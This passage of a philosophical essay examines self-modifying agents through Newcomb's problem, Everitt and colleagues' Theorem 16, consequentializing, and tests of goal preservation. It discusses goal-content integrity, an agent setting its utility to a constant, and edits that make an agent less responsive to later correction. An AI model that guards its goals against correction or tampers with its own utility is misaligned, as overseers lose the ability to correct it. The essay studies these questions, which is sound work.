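Hibbard's condition that the environment can't read the agent's program excludes a predictor who scans source code. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption, modification independence, under which the agent's utilities and its beliefs about the next percept may depend on what it has done in the world but not on its edits to itself. They describe this assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But Newcomb's predictor reads the agent's internals without damaging them, so the assumption requires privacy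 as well as integrity.

The program in the earlier example can edit itself at 7am, is scanned at 8am and faces the boxes at 9am. Suppose it can install either one-boxing or two-boxing code without doing anything else differently. Modification independence requires it to assign the same probability *p* to a full box in both cases. Two-boxing code then has higher expected utility, so a program that already takes both boxes has no reason to change. If its beliefs instead accurately reflect how its code affects the prediction, it rewrites itself to one-box. The proof of Theorem 16 then fails at its first step, because the best value the agent can achieve depends on its edits.

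A 6am scan does fit the model, because no edit at 7am can affect what the predictor found. In that case the theorem's result matches what a CDT agent would do, which is to keep taking both boxes.

Modification independence also excludes the agent that can rewrite itself before someone copies it, because the edit changes what its twin does. It excludes counterfactual mugging too, because Omega's payment after one result of the coin toss depends on the agent's policy for the other. Demski and colleagues' Policy Fairness is a weaker assumption that allows payoffs to depend on the agent's policy, but not on how it came to have that policy. Omohundro's exceptions also violate modification independence, since Shulman's agent deters attackers who look at its utility function, and the marketer pays for the edit itself.

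The assumption of constant discounting excludes present-biased agents, which have a reason to install successors that will wait for larger rewards. The proof of Theorem 16 requires that, judged from the start, the first policy is at least as good as any successor after every later percept. This is false for a present-biased agent, because the policy that looks best each day is not the one that looks best from day 0.

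Weights tied to particular dates don't cause this problem. Utility in the model depends on the history, and the length of the history gives the date, so a utility function can count day 0 in full and halve the weight of every later day. The successor that a present-biased agent writes on day 0 has weights of this kind. If its δ is below 1 and nobody responds to its edits, Theorem 16 applies, so it will make only harmless changes from then on.

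Everitt and colleagues don't discuss Newcomb's problem or present bias, so this is an inference from their assumptions. If it is right, those assumptions exclude both main reasons an agent might have for changing its decision procedure. The theorem then gives good support to Omohundro's argument in a world where nobody reads or rewards the agent's edits, but it is no evidence that a CDT agent would leave itself unchanged when it expects to meet predictors.

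### Agents that make mistakes

The theorem also requires a perfect maximiser. One might hope that an agent that is nearly perfect would be nearly as safe. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this depends on the kind of imperfection. They kept modification independence and constant discounting and examined four kinds of agent:

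- An agent with imperfect optimisation chooses a course whose expected value is up to ε below the best available.
- An agent with an inaccurate utility function is wrong by up to ε about the correct utility of each step.
- An agent with inaccurate beliefs is wrong by up to ε about the probabilities of what it will observe next.
- An agent with an inaccurate discount factor gives too little weight to the future, though at a constant rate.

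For each, they worked out how much future value the agent might have lost by step *t*, compared with the best it could still achieve from there. They use this loss as a measure of misalignment. At worst, it comes to:

Imperfect optimisation: ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

Inaccurate utility function: 2ε/(1 − γ)

Inaccurate beliefs: 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

Only the loss from imperfect optimisation depends on *t*, and it grows exponentially with *t*. The formula for an inaccurate discount factor is more complicated but doesn't contain *t* either. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, an agent can achieve a utility of at most 10, and the worst losses are as follows.

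| Step | Imperfect optimisation | Inaccurate utility function | Inaccurate beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 41 | 0.68 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 61 | 5.6 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| 67 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.65 |

The loss grows because the agent measures its error from step 1, when distant steps hardly count. A loss of *x* at step *t* counts as only γ^(t−1) · *x* at step 1. Tětek and colleagues construct an example with two actions, one worth 1 at every step and the other worth nothing. Each policy installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies take the good action and every later one takes the worthless action. Judged from step 1, this chain is within 0.01 of the best possible plan, but from step 67 onward the agent gets none of the value still available.

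An agent with inaccurate knowledge doesn't decay in this way. It may be wrong about the correct utilities, but it optimises perfectly for the utilities it has, so it won't install a successor that does worse by them. For example, if one action is worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99, it may choose the worse action at every step. It then loses 0.02 each time, which adds up to 0.2, but it would lose just as much if it couldn't edit itself. The result for the discount factor fits Strotz's finding that an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate doesn't change its preferences between future outcomes merely because time passes.

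These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an agent with imperfect optimisation need not do so badly. Someone who discounts the future as the agent does has nothing to worry about, because the agent never loses more than ε by that measure. The decay matters to designers who want good results far ahead and used discounting only to make the calculations manageable. In the model, people have no way to correct the agent, and the agent cannot reason separately about its own tendency to make mistakes. The paper leaves open whether an agent that knew about this tendency would be more reluctant to edit itself.

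The same paper claims that even for perfect maximisers, Theorem 16 holds only with probability 1 and not in every case. Any exceptions would have to follow percepts that the agent considers impossible. The original paper seems to rule out such exceptions by giving every percept a positive probability.

### Changes to learning and the problem of checking successors

Theorem 16 assumes that an agent can work out how good each possible successor would be. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that accept a rewrite only after verifying that it is an improvement, and derives limits on what they can verify. It builds on ideas related to Rice's theorem, by which no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Here the property is a relation between the current agent and its proposed replacement. The difficulty comes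 from programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions, so a better measure of improvement can't remove it. The paper's remedy is to bound the evaluation and consider only a finite set of proposals.

Other recent work concerns edits that change how an agent learns. A learning agent chooses a predictor from some class, and an edit can enlarge that class. A richer class can fit more patterns, but the agent then needs more data before a good fit is strong evidence that the predictor will work on new data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that an agent that edits itself keeps its guarantee of learning from limited data, whatever the source of the data, if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the classes its edits could lead to, taken together.

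An agent can break this condition without changing its utility function. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) divides a self-modifying agent into five parts: what it can represent, how it updates, which edits it accepts, its memory, and its reward or utility interface. An agent that edits how it updates may keep performing well for a while but respond less and less to later correction. A realistic agent would avoid such an edit if it foresaw the harm, but an agent that is still learning has to judge its edits from limited data and may not foresee it.

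These results don't replace modification independence with an assumption that allows for predictors. A theory that allowed for them would probably have to treat the agent as part of the world it reasons about, and its edits to itself as events that others can observe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) sets out what a theory of such agents should achieve, but explicitly leaves out policies that the agent or its environment modifies. Tětek and colleagues suspect that self-modification may not even be definable for such agents, because no clear boundary separates the agent from its environment.

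## Can every change of procedure be redescribed as a change of values?

When a CDT agent rewrites itself to take one box, it seems to change how it decides while still wanting only money. A sceptic could say instead that the agent still follows CDT but has come to value taking one box. We can't refute this by pointing to the agent's choices, because any pattern of choices fits some utility function. If a change of procedure can always be redescribed in this way, it is unclear what distinguishes it from a change of values.

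### A utility function that rewards the policy

Everitt and colleagues give the construction when they compare policy modification with utility modification. Take any policy π, and let the agent's utility at each step depend only on whether it has just done what π prescribes:

u^π(hₖ) = 1 if the latest action in hₖ is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, the maximum. Any departure from π gives it less, so π is optimal for u^π however strange π is. Everitt and colleagues state this for agents that can't modify themselves.

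In Newcomb's problem, the function assigns 1 to taking one box and 0 to taking both, regardless of the money. A CDT agent with this utility function takes one box whatever it believes about the prediction. So do an EDT agent and an agent that judges each act by its worst possible outcome. All three rules give the same answer because utility depends only on the agent's own act, which means the utility function now determines the choice that was left to the decision procedure.

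Every change of procedure can be redescribed as a change of values only if outcomes include what the agent did. Suppose outcomes are just amounts of money, and consider an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but takes the larger sum when both boxes are open and nobody has predicted its choice. It must prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent with these preferences takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem too, whatever probability it gives to the opaque box being full. No utility function over money alone can make CDT produce this agent's choices, so the sceptic has to let the agent also care about how it got the money.

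Several theorems show that an agent with consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people had concluded that a very capable AI system would therefore pursue goals, perhaps dangerously. The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour fits some utility function, so a system can maximise one without having goals in the ordinary sense. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, AI Impacts' response to Shah, illustrates his premise with a creature that only twitches, whose behaviour perfectly fits a utility function that rewards each twitch.

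Shah's point also weakens the sceptic's argument. If a utility function is anything that fits an agent's behaviour, then "its values changed" means only that its policy changed. A CDT agent that rewrites itself changes its values in this sense, but we can also say that it changed its procedure and still wants only money.

### The same move in ethics

Moral philosophers have debated a similar move, called consequentializing. A consequentialist holds that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome ranks against the outcomes of the alternatives. Many people think that some acts, such as breaking a promise, can be wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. *Consequentializing moral theories* (Portmore 2007) gives a recipe for turning their view into a consequentialist one. Whatever the original view treats as relevant to whether acts are right, the new version treats as relevant to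 how outcomes rank. If breaking promises is wrong, outcomes in which the agent breaks a promise rank lower.

Sometimes the ranking has to be specific to one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry describes Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so under an impartial ranking he should break his. If that would be wrong, Abe's ranking must treat breaking one promise himself as worse than two other people breaking theirs. u^π is partial in the same way, since it rewards an agent for following π but not for getting others to follow it.

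Jamie Dreier argues that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist counterpart that agrees with it about every act. He thinks the two are the same view in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If the same were true of agents, "it changed its procedure" and "it changed its values" would be two ways of reporting one fact. Campbell Brown doubts that such a counterpart always exists. A moral view might hold that every option in some dilemma is wrong, but a ranking without cycles always leaves at least one option that nothing outranks, and consequentialism would permit that option.

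Even if Dreier is right, this doesn't help a sceptic who says the CDT agent has *really* changed its values, because redescription also works in other directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one could make utilitarianism Kantian by assuming that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximises pleasure over pain. Likewise, one could insist that an agent with a taste for single boxes values only money and follows a peculiar rule.

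Other philosophers hold that two views can differ even when they agree about acts. W. D. Ross held that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. On his account, the consequentialist version reverses the explanation by saying that it is wrong because it is bad. People can also agree about acts for different reasons. A utilitarian maximises happiness because happiness is what matters, while a believer might do so because God commands it. They could act alike all their lives, but if the believer became convinced that God wants people to torture children, he would have to conclude that doing so was right.

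According to *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, the more important question is whether anyone *should* consequentialize a theory, assuming that it is possible. *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?* presents a dilemma for doing so. Either the new version leaves out something that mattered in the original theory, and so gives different verdicts, or it includes everything and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism. Redescriptions of a one-boxing agent face much the same dilemma.

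### Two agents that both take one box

Agent R values only money. It has adopted the rule "take one box when someone has predicted my choice" and otherwise follows CDT. Agent V still follows CDT in every case, but it now values the act of taking one box at an extra $2,000.

In the ordinary problem, V values taking one box at 1,000,000*p* + 2,000 and taking both at 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so it takes one. R also takes one box, because of its rule, but their choices differ once the circumstances change.

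| | R | V |
|---|---|---|
| 99% predictor, $1,000 in the clear box | Takes one, expects $990,000 | Takes one, expects $990,000 |
| No predictor, both boxes open, $1,000 in the smaller | Takes both | Takes one, forgoes $1,000 |
| 99% predictor, $5,000 in the clear box | Takes one, expects $990,000 | Takes both, expects $15,000 |

In the second case, nobody has predicted anything, so R takes all the money. V leaves $1,000 behind because it likes taking one box. In the third case, the $5,000 outweighs V's $2,000 bonus, so V takes both boxes. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the opaque box empty, so V can expect only $15,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $5,000). A bonus of $6,000 would have made V take one box, but V would then give up as much as $6,000 whenever it chose between open boxes that nobody had made predictions about.

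The sceptic can answer that V was a poor redescription of R. Let W be a CDT agent that gets its bonus only when someone has predicted its choice, and let the bonus always be worth $1 more than the clear box contains. W makes the same choice as R in all three cases. But W would pay up to $4,000 to have someone put $5,000 in the clear box instead of $1,000, whereas R would pay nothing. W would still leave that box behind, but a fuller box means a bigger bonus.

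The sceptic can fix this by replacing W's bonus with an equally strong dislike of taking both boxes when someone has predicted its choice. W then always takes one box against a predictor, so it never does what it dislikes, and it no longer cares how much it leaves behind. Each repair copies another piece of R's policy into W's utility function. If the sceptic keeps going, the result is u^π, which can match R everywhere but explains nothing beyond what R's policy already specifies.

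### Which differences may an agent care about?

The philosopher John Broome argued that people can't be free to redescribe outcomes however they like. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences form a cycle, which decision theorists ordinarily treat as irrational. Maurice replies that staying home is a different outcome when the alternative was mountaineering, because it then makes him look like a coward. If he counts "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of the mountains" as two outcomes, he can rank the first highest and the second lowest, and the cycle disappears.

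Some distinctions like this seem fine. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest picks a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But when choosing between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one, because the host will get the other. Taking the large apple is ruder when it leaves the host with the small one, and it is reasonable to care about that.

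But if any distinction between outcomes is allowed, an agent can explain away every cycle, and the requirement to avoid cycles rules nothing out. Broome suggested two remedies. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let the agent draw any distinction, but require indifference between the outcomes unless there is a good reason to prefer one. Both remedies imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Moderate followers of David Hume can't accept that, because they think rationality requires only consistency. Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, concluded that they must either allow any pattern of choices or stop being Humeans.

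Broome's first remedy would exclude most of the sceptic's utility functions. The number of boxes does not seem to make it rational to prefer one way of getting $1,000,000 to another. If it doesn't, R's outcomes are just amounts of money. No utility function over money makes a CDT agent choose as R does, so in that case R must have changed its procedure.

Other cases are less clear. A rescued hitchhiker who pays the driver may reasonably care about keeping their word, so Broome's principle doesn't settle whether the hitchhiker has an unusual rule or an ordinary value. The principle also concerns what it is rational to prefer, but real agents can have irrational preferences, so an engineer could build V even if its preference for single boxes is irrational.

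Dreier proposed a less restrictive test in *Rational preference* (1996). As Mamou explains it, we should ask Maurice whether he would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, a choice nobody could ever offer him. His original preferences are rational if he would, because he cares about what he turned down, but not if he just hadn't noticed the cycle.

Mamou objects that this test can check for the wrong distinction. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she does so because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. She needs to distinguish two kinds of trip to Rome, not two ways of staying home. She may therefore fail the test designed for Maurice, though her reason seems as good as his. Mamou thinks we can't use standard decision theory to check whether a problem is described correctly, because applying the theory means assuming that the description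 already includes everything relevant to the agent. This limitation also makes it hard to decide whether "took one box" belongs in a description of Newcomb's problem.

### Acquiring a value as a commitment

An agent can also make V's kind of change on purpose, because its values affect how other people treat it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a house worth $20,000 to one buyer and $10,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He would now rather lose the house than pay $16,001, and a seller who knows this does best to accept $16,000.

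Schelling's buyer attaches a penalty to an option without changing his values. But a buyer who hated paying more than $16,000 as much as he hated losing $5,000 would bargain just as well, as long as the seller could tell. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions often work this way. In his example, Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. Jones could get it back by going to court, but he would lose $300 in earnings. If Jones cares only about money, he won't go, and Smith can safely steal the briefcase. If Smith can see that Jones would be outraged enough to go anyway, he won't steal it, and Jones keeps both his briefcase and his earnings.

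Changing an agent's values has different side effects from giving it a rule. Suppose that Jones's outrage makes going to court worth an extra $500 to him. If a thief who knew nothing about him takes the briefcase, Jones still goes to court and loses $100 on balance, even though his temper could not have deterred that thief. If court would cost him $1,000, he stays at home, and a thief who knows this can steal from him freely. V has the same two problems. It acts on its taste at a loss even when nobody has predicted its choice, and it stops acting on that taste when the loss would be large enough. Jones would avoid both problems if he followed a rule like R's, "go to court if the thief could have known that I would".

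An acquired value also stays with the agent after it has served its purpose. Schelling's bet covers only one house, but a buyer who has come to hate paying more than $16,000 may later refuse to pay $17,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him, even when the owner really can't sell for less.

Frank's account also explains why people might do better with feelings than with rules. People show emotions in ways that are hard to fake, such as blushing, whereas a private resolution may leave no visible sign. People can also drop a resolution when keeping it goes against their interests, but guilt is harder to get rid of, and it makes cheating less attractive just when they would otherwise gain from it. Feelings are less necessary for a program whose code others can inspect, because they can read its rule directly.

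### Telling the two changes apart

Watching an agent in new situations can help show whether its values or its procedure changed. If it leaves money in open boxes when nobody has made a prediction, it probably likes taking one box. If it takes one box however much the clear box contains, but only when someone has predicted its choice, it is probably following a rule. No finite set of observations can prove either explanation, because some utility function will always fit everything the agent has done so far. Still, a short description that has correctly predicted several new cases is better supported than one that needs another clause for each new case.

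What an agent would pay for can reveal more than which boxes it takes. V would pay $1,500 to choose between two empty boxes, because it values taking one at $2,000. R would not. In the $5,000 problem, V would pay up to $977,000 before the prediction for a button that bound it to take one box. Without the button, V foresees that it will take both boxes and get $15,000 in expectation, while taking one would be worth $992,000 by its own values. R has no use for the button.

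The two agents also respond differently to an offer to undo their changes. Suppose they will never meet another predictor but will often choose between open boxes, with $1,000 in the smaller one. R would be indifferent to the offer, because its rule no longer affects anything. V would pay up to $1,000 for each future choice to stay as it is, because its restored self would take the extra $1,000 and give up something V values at $2,000.

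Once the sceptic has repaired W, it can pass all of these tests. To distinguish it from R, we would have to look at how it works. Suppose an engineer can replace an agent's utility function and leave everything else alone. She makes R value only paperclips and offers it Newcomb's problem with paperclips in place of dollars. R still takes one box, because its rule does not depend on money. If she does the same to W, she removes its dislike of taking both boxes. W is then an ordinary CDT agent that wants paperclips, so it takes both.

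This test applies only to agents with a utility function that someone can replace separately. A programmer who writes one module for values and another for choosing has built such an agent, but could still put the rule "avoid taking both boxes when someone has predicted the choice" in either module. Simplicity won't always determine which module the rule belongs in. It counts against u^π, which has to specify a whole policy, but the shortest descriptions of R and W are about equally long.

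A person's values are not clearly marked off from their procedure for deciding. Someone who has always kept their promises may follow a rule, dislike breaking their word, or have a habit that began as one of these and became the other. If these descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone could put the person in, and nothing in their brain fits one description better than another, there may be no further fact about which is correct.

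## Which of these changes preserve the agent's goals?

Anyone who relies on an agent to pursue a goal will want to know whether it still pursues that goal after changing itself. They can check this in at least four ways, and many of the changes that CDT agents and present-biased agents make will pass some checks and fail others.

### Four tests

- **Function test:** the new agent has the same utility function as the old one.
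- **Ranking test:** the new agent ranks complete outcomes as the old one did.
- **Gain test:** the old agent expects to get more of what it values by making the change.
- **Act test:** each thing the new agent does is, when it does it, the best available act by the old utility function.

The function test is the easiest to apply to a program, because an engineer can compare the old code with the new. It also matches Everitt and colleagues' distinction between modifying a utility function and modifying a policy.

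The case for the ranking test is that many different utility functions can represent the same values. Doubling every number in a function, for example, changes the code but not the agent's preferences. Preferences can also change while the code stays the same, as happened with the selfish copies, whose function still favoured "me" after the word had come to refer to someone else.

The gain test comes from Omohundro's point that an agent judges a new goal by the goal it already has. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) gives the example of a paperclip-making machine that considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. The machine compares how many paperclips each goal would lead to, which will usually favour its present goal. But a new goal would pass the test if adopting it somehow led to more paperclips.

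The act test measures what matters most to people who depend on the agent, because an agent that kept its old utility function but acted against it would be useless to them. Theorem 16 in Everitt and colleagues' paper guarantees that a realistic agent's successors will pass this test.

### Six changes compared

The table applies the tests to six changes. In each case, the predictor is right 99% of the time, the clear box holds $1,000, and the agent makes the change before the predictor scans the agent.

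| Change | Function test | Ranking test | Gain test | Act test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent adopts Son-of-CDT | Pass: it values only money | Pass: more money above less | Pass: $990,000 instead of $11,000 | Fail by CDT: it leaves $1,000 behind |
| CDT agent adopts UDT | Pass, unless it was selfish | Pass, unless it was selfish | Usually a pass, but Son-of-CDT may gain more | Fail by CDT: it leaves $1,000 behind, even after older scans |
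| Ulysses has himself tied to the mast | Pass: the ropes change nothing in him | Pass: the song reverses his ranking, but the ropes don't | Pass: he hears the song and lives | Pass: he sails on |
| Present-biased agent fixes today's weights | Fail: "today" becomes "day 0" | Pass: it still prefers the later $150 | Pass: 75 instead of 50 | Pass by day 0's weights |
| CDT agent comes to value one-boxing for itself | Fail: one-boxing now has a bonus | Fail: it can prefer less money | Pass, if it meets enough predictors | Fail by CDT: it leaves $1,000 behind |
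| Chess agent sets its utility to 1 | Fail: the function is now constant | Fail: winning and losing are now equal | Fail: 1.4 instead of 5 | Fail: it has no reason to play well |

Selfish agents are an exception because a UDT agent's utility function doesn't mark anyone as "me", so a selfish agent would have to change its values to adopt UDT.

By the CDT agent's own calculation, adopting UDT is better than staying as it is unless old scans outnumber new ones by more than 979 to 1. Each old scan would cost it $1,000 if it adopted UDT. Son-of-CDT avoids that cost, so the agent would prefer it to UDT.

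The function and ranking tests give opposite results for the present-biased agent. Suppose it has a β of 0.5 and can have $100 on day 10 or $150 on day 11. On day 0 it prefers the $150. If it keeps its formula, it will prefer the $100 by day 10. It can prevent this reversal by fixing its weights on day 0, but that changes its formula. Someone who wanted to preserve what the agent cared about on day 0 should therefore let it edit its formula.

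### Goals that are worth changing

An agent that comes to value one-boxing for its own sake passes only the gain test. It no longer values exactly what it did, but the change gets it more of what it used to value. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, allows for such cases in his account of "goal-content integrity", an agent's keeping its final goals. His argument for it is much like Omohundro's and doesn't apply to subgoals, which an agent will often revise as it learns.

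Bostrom thinks keeping its final goals may matter more to a software agent than surviving. A program that can copy itself and move between computers may not need to preserve any particular copy, or even its memories and personality, as long as some program continues to pursue its goals.

But the reason to keep a goal is instrumental, so other considerations can outweigh it. For instance, an agent that might lose valuable deals because nobody trusts it to do its part could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the same exception, an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. Bostrom also mentions agents that change their goals because others want them to, or because they already want to be motivated by something else, such as compassion. People sometimes choose such changes too. Someone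 who isn't fond of children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

Bostrom also describes an EDT agent that believes similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe. It might make itself care about them, because this would be evidence that they had made themselves care about agents like it. He notes that it could get the same result without changing its goals if it acted each time as if it cared. The first option resembles agent V, which values one-boxing, and the second resembles agent R, which follows a rule but still values only money. The agent may gain equally from either option, but only the second passes the function and ranking tests.

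*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the argument that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has. In one example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. By then she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue it.

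A critic in the paper's forum discussion replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The work takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she neglects a necessary means to something she still wants, so she makes her mistake on the first day. A co-author answers that an agent could judge the future by its current goal and still not mind failing at that goal after abandoning it.

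Such an agent is possible, but it isn't the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. A realistic chess agent cares now about its later games, whether or not it will still care when it plays them, so it has a reason to keep its goal. The paper's argument shows that this kind of concern is an extra assumption about the agent. The paper doesn't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals, and one of its authors accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* finds that instrumental rationality biases agents towards preserving their desires, even if chosen at random.

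### The bound one-boxer

The CDT program edits itself at 7am, before the predictor's 8am scan, and takes only the opaque box at 9am. It passes the first three tests in the table, so it seems to have kept its goal of making money.

But the program used CDT to choose the edit, and according to CDT its act at 9am is a mistake, because the scan is over by then. The program therefore fails the act test under the same rule that led it to make the edit.

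Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out for the program, because the theorem assumes that nothing in the environment responds to an agent's edits, but Newcomb's predictor does respond to them.

The act test's result also depends on which decision theory defines the "best" act. Under EDT the program passes, though it would fail if it could see a million dollars in the opaque box. The old utility function is the same in each case and doesn't determine which theory to use.

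The program would pass the act test if we instead judged its whole policy from 7am, but the act test would then be the same as the gain test. A causal decision theorist can also accept that the program fails and say that it was rational for the program to make itself act irrationally later. Losing $1,000 at 9am doesn't show that the program stopped wanting money.

The agent that values one-boxing for its own sake is harder to defend. It would leave $1,000 behind even if both boxes were open and nobody had predicted its choice. Under CDT, EDT and UDT, that would be a mistake if the agent wanted only money.

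### Is the procedure part of the goal?

Soares and Fallenstein think an agent's optimization target includes its method of working out consequences as well as its preferences, so keeping the preferences isn't enough. One of their examples is an EDT agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. The agent therefore treats taking the best act as evidence of damage, which it would pay a lot to repair. As a result, it may conclude that the inferior act is better, even though its preferences are exactly what its designers wanted.

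If an agent's goal is the optimization target it pursues, a CDT agent can lose its goal by not modifying itself, because its target will drift after the scan. It keeps its target if it rewrites itself at 7am. Converting to UDT would change the target because UDT uses a different decision method, even though the agent would still want money. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers have to get the decision method right as well as the preferences.

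A method of working out consequences usually seems separate from the goal it serves. If someone saving for retirement forgets about compound interest and later learns to include it, we would say that they have become better at pursuing the same goal. Their old method would have led them to accept the correction once they saw how the savings grew. By contrast, CDT and UDT agents can agree about everything that will actually happen and still disagree about what would have happened if they had chosen differently, and they may never be able to settle that disagreement by observation.

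Another view is that a decision procedure is only a means to an agent's goals, so changing the procedure does not change the goals, and the gain test shows whether the change is worthwhile. Bostrom treats reasoning ability similarly. For example, someone with inconsistent probabilities could accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, but if they never bet, fixing the inconsistency may not be worth the effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier and McClennen similarly hold that a rational agent uses whichever way of deliberating best serves its concerns.

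This explains why a CDT agent can replace its decision procedure and still see itself as trying to make money. But an agent also needs a procedure to decide which replacement would serve it best. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent both want only money, their shared goal doesn't settle which procedure is the better way to get it, because each would assess the other's procedure by its own.

### Whose goal is it?

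All four tests treat the old agent's goals as the ones to preserve. That is questionable when an agent's preferences change over time. On day 0 the present-biased agent wants to wait, but on day 10 it wants the $100, so one could argue that it has no single goal to preserve. If so, binding the agent only makes its day 0 preference override its day 10 preference.

One of Derek Parfit's examples, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), illustrates this conflict. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. He worries that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think of the man who asks as "his corrupted later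 self". She promises, and his ideals later fade.

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) argues that personal identity consists only of physical and psychological continuity, and that a person's past commitments bind them less when their psychological connections to their past self are weaker. This could support either the young Russian or his older self. His wife might think that only the young man can release her from her promise, and that he no longer exists. But if the older man is so different, it is unclear why the young man should decide what happens to the older man's land.

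This argument is weaker for the present-biased agent. Between day 0 and day 10, the agent may keep nearly all its memories, plans and character traits, and its desire for the $100 may be gone by day 11. Treating its two selves as different people would be an exaggeration. If it waits, its day 11 self will probably be glad it did, whereas the Russian may never again agree with the young man who signed the document.

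Passing the tests doesn't show that binding is good for the person, though. Bostrom quotes another of Parfit's examples, about a man who cares about all his future pains except those on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone. Suppose on Monday he signs a binding contract to suffer agony on Tuesday in exchange for avoiding a mild headache on Wednesday. Like Ulysses's ropes, the contract passes all four tests when judged by his Monday preferences. He will regret it on Tuesday, and most people would say his regret is justified.

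One way to deal with such conflicts is to take the values of every self into account. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew asks whether people should decide by their past, present or future values, or by some combination of them, and argues for a weighted average of the values of all their selves. He rejects the idea that a person has one true utility function behind the changes. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he applies this approach to his own decision about whether to adopt a child, and suggests treating himself as a collective of selves with different values.

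This approach gives plausible answers in the two simpler cases. Suppose only the day 0 and day 10 selves count, and we can compare their utilities. Both value waiting for the $150 at 75. The day 0 self values taking the $100 at 50, and the day 10 self values it at 100. If the day 10 self has weight *w*, the average value of taking the $100 is 50 + 50*w*, so the agent should wait unless *w* is above one half. In the Tuesday case, if the agony is a hundred times as bad as the headache, the man should refuse the contract as long as his Tuesday self has more than 1% of the weight.

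It is harder to apply when a choice determines which selves will exist. Suppose we average how satisfied the chess agent's present and future selves would be with each option. If the agent leaves itself alone, both selves have a satisfaction of 5. If it sets its utility to 1, its present self's satisfaction is 1.4 and its future self's is 10. With weight *w* on the present self and 1 − *w* on the future self, the average for this second option is 10 − 8.6*w*. This exceeds 5 when *w* is below about 0.58, so in that case the agent should set its utility to 1.

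One could avoid this result by giving more weight to the present self, or by ignoring values that come from tampering. But someone who has a child may also come to value things they didn't value before, and be glad of the choice for that reason. We would need to explain why the parent's new values should count and the chess agent's should not. It is also unclear why the present self should accept the average if it doesn't already care what its other selves want. Strotz said that old plans give today's self no reason to obey them, and he could say the same of the average.

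The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice mostly sets aside people who have changed so much that they have no large, lasting concerns, and says that inconsistency over time may be inevitable for them. Someone who wants a decent retirement but keeps spending their savings has a lasting concern, and binding can serve it. The Russian may have no lasting concern that includes both his youthful socialism and his later wish to keep the land, so there may be no answer to the question of which goal his document should preserve.

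This problem doesn't arise for the CDT program that binds itself before Newcomb's problem, because it ranks amounts of money the same way at 7am and 9am. At 9am it might prefer to take the clear box as well, but it would still prefer to have made the edit, which is probably why the other box contains a million dollars. A program that never made the edit would also prefer to have made it. When Ulysses hears the Sirens, by contrast, he wishes that nobody had tied him up.
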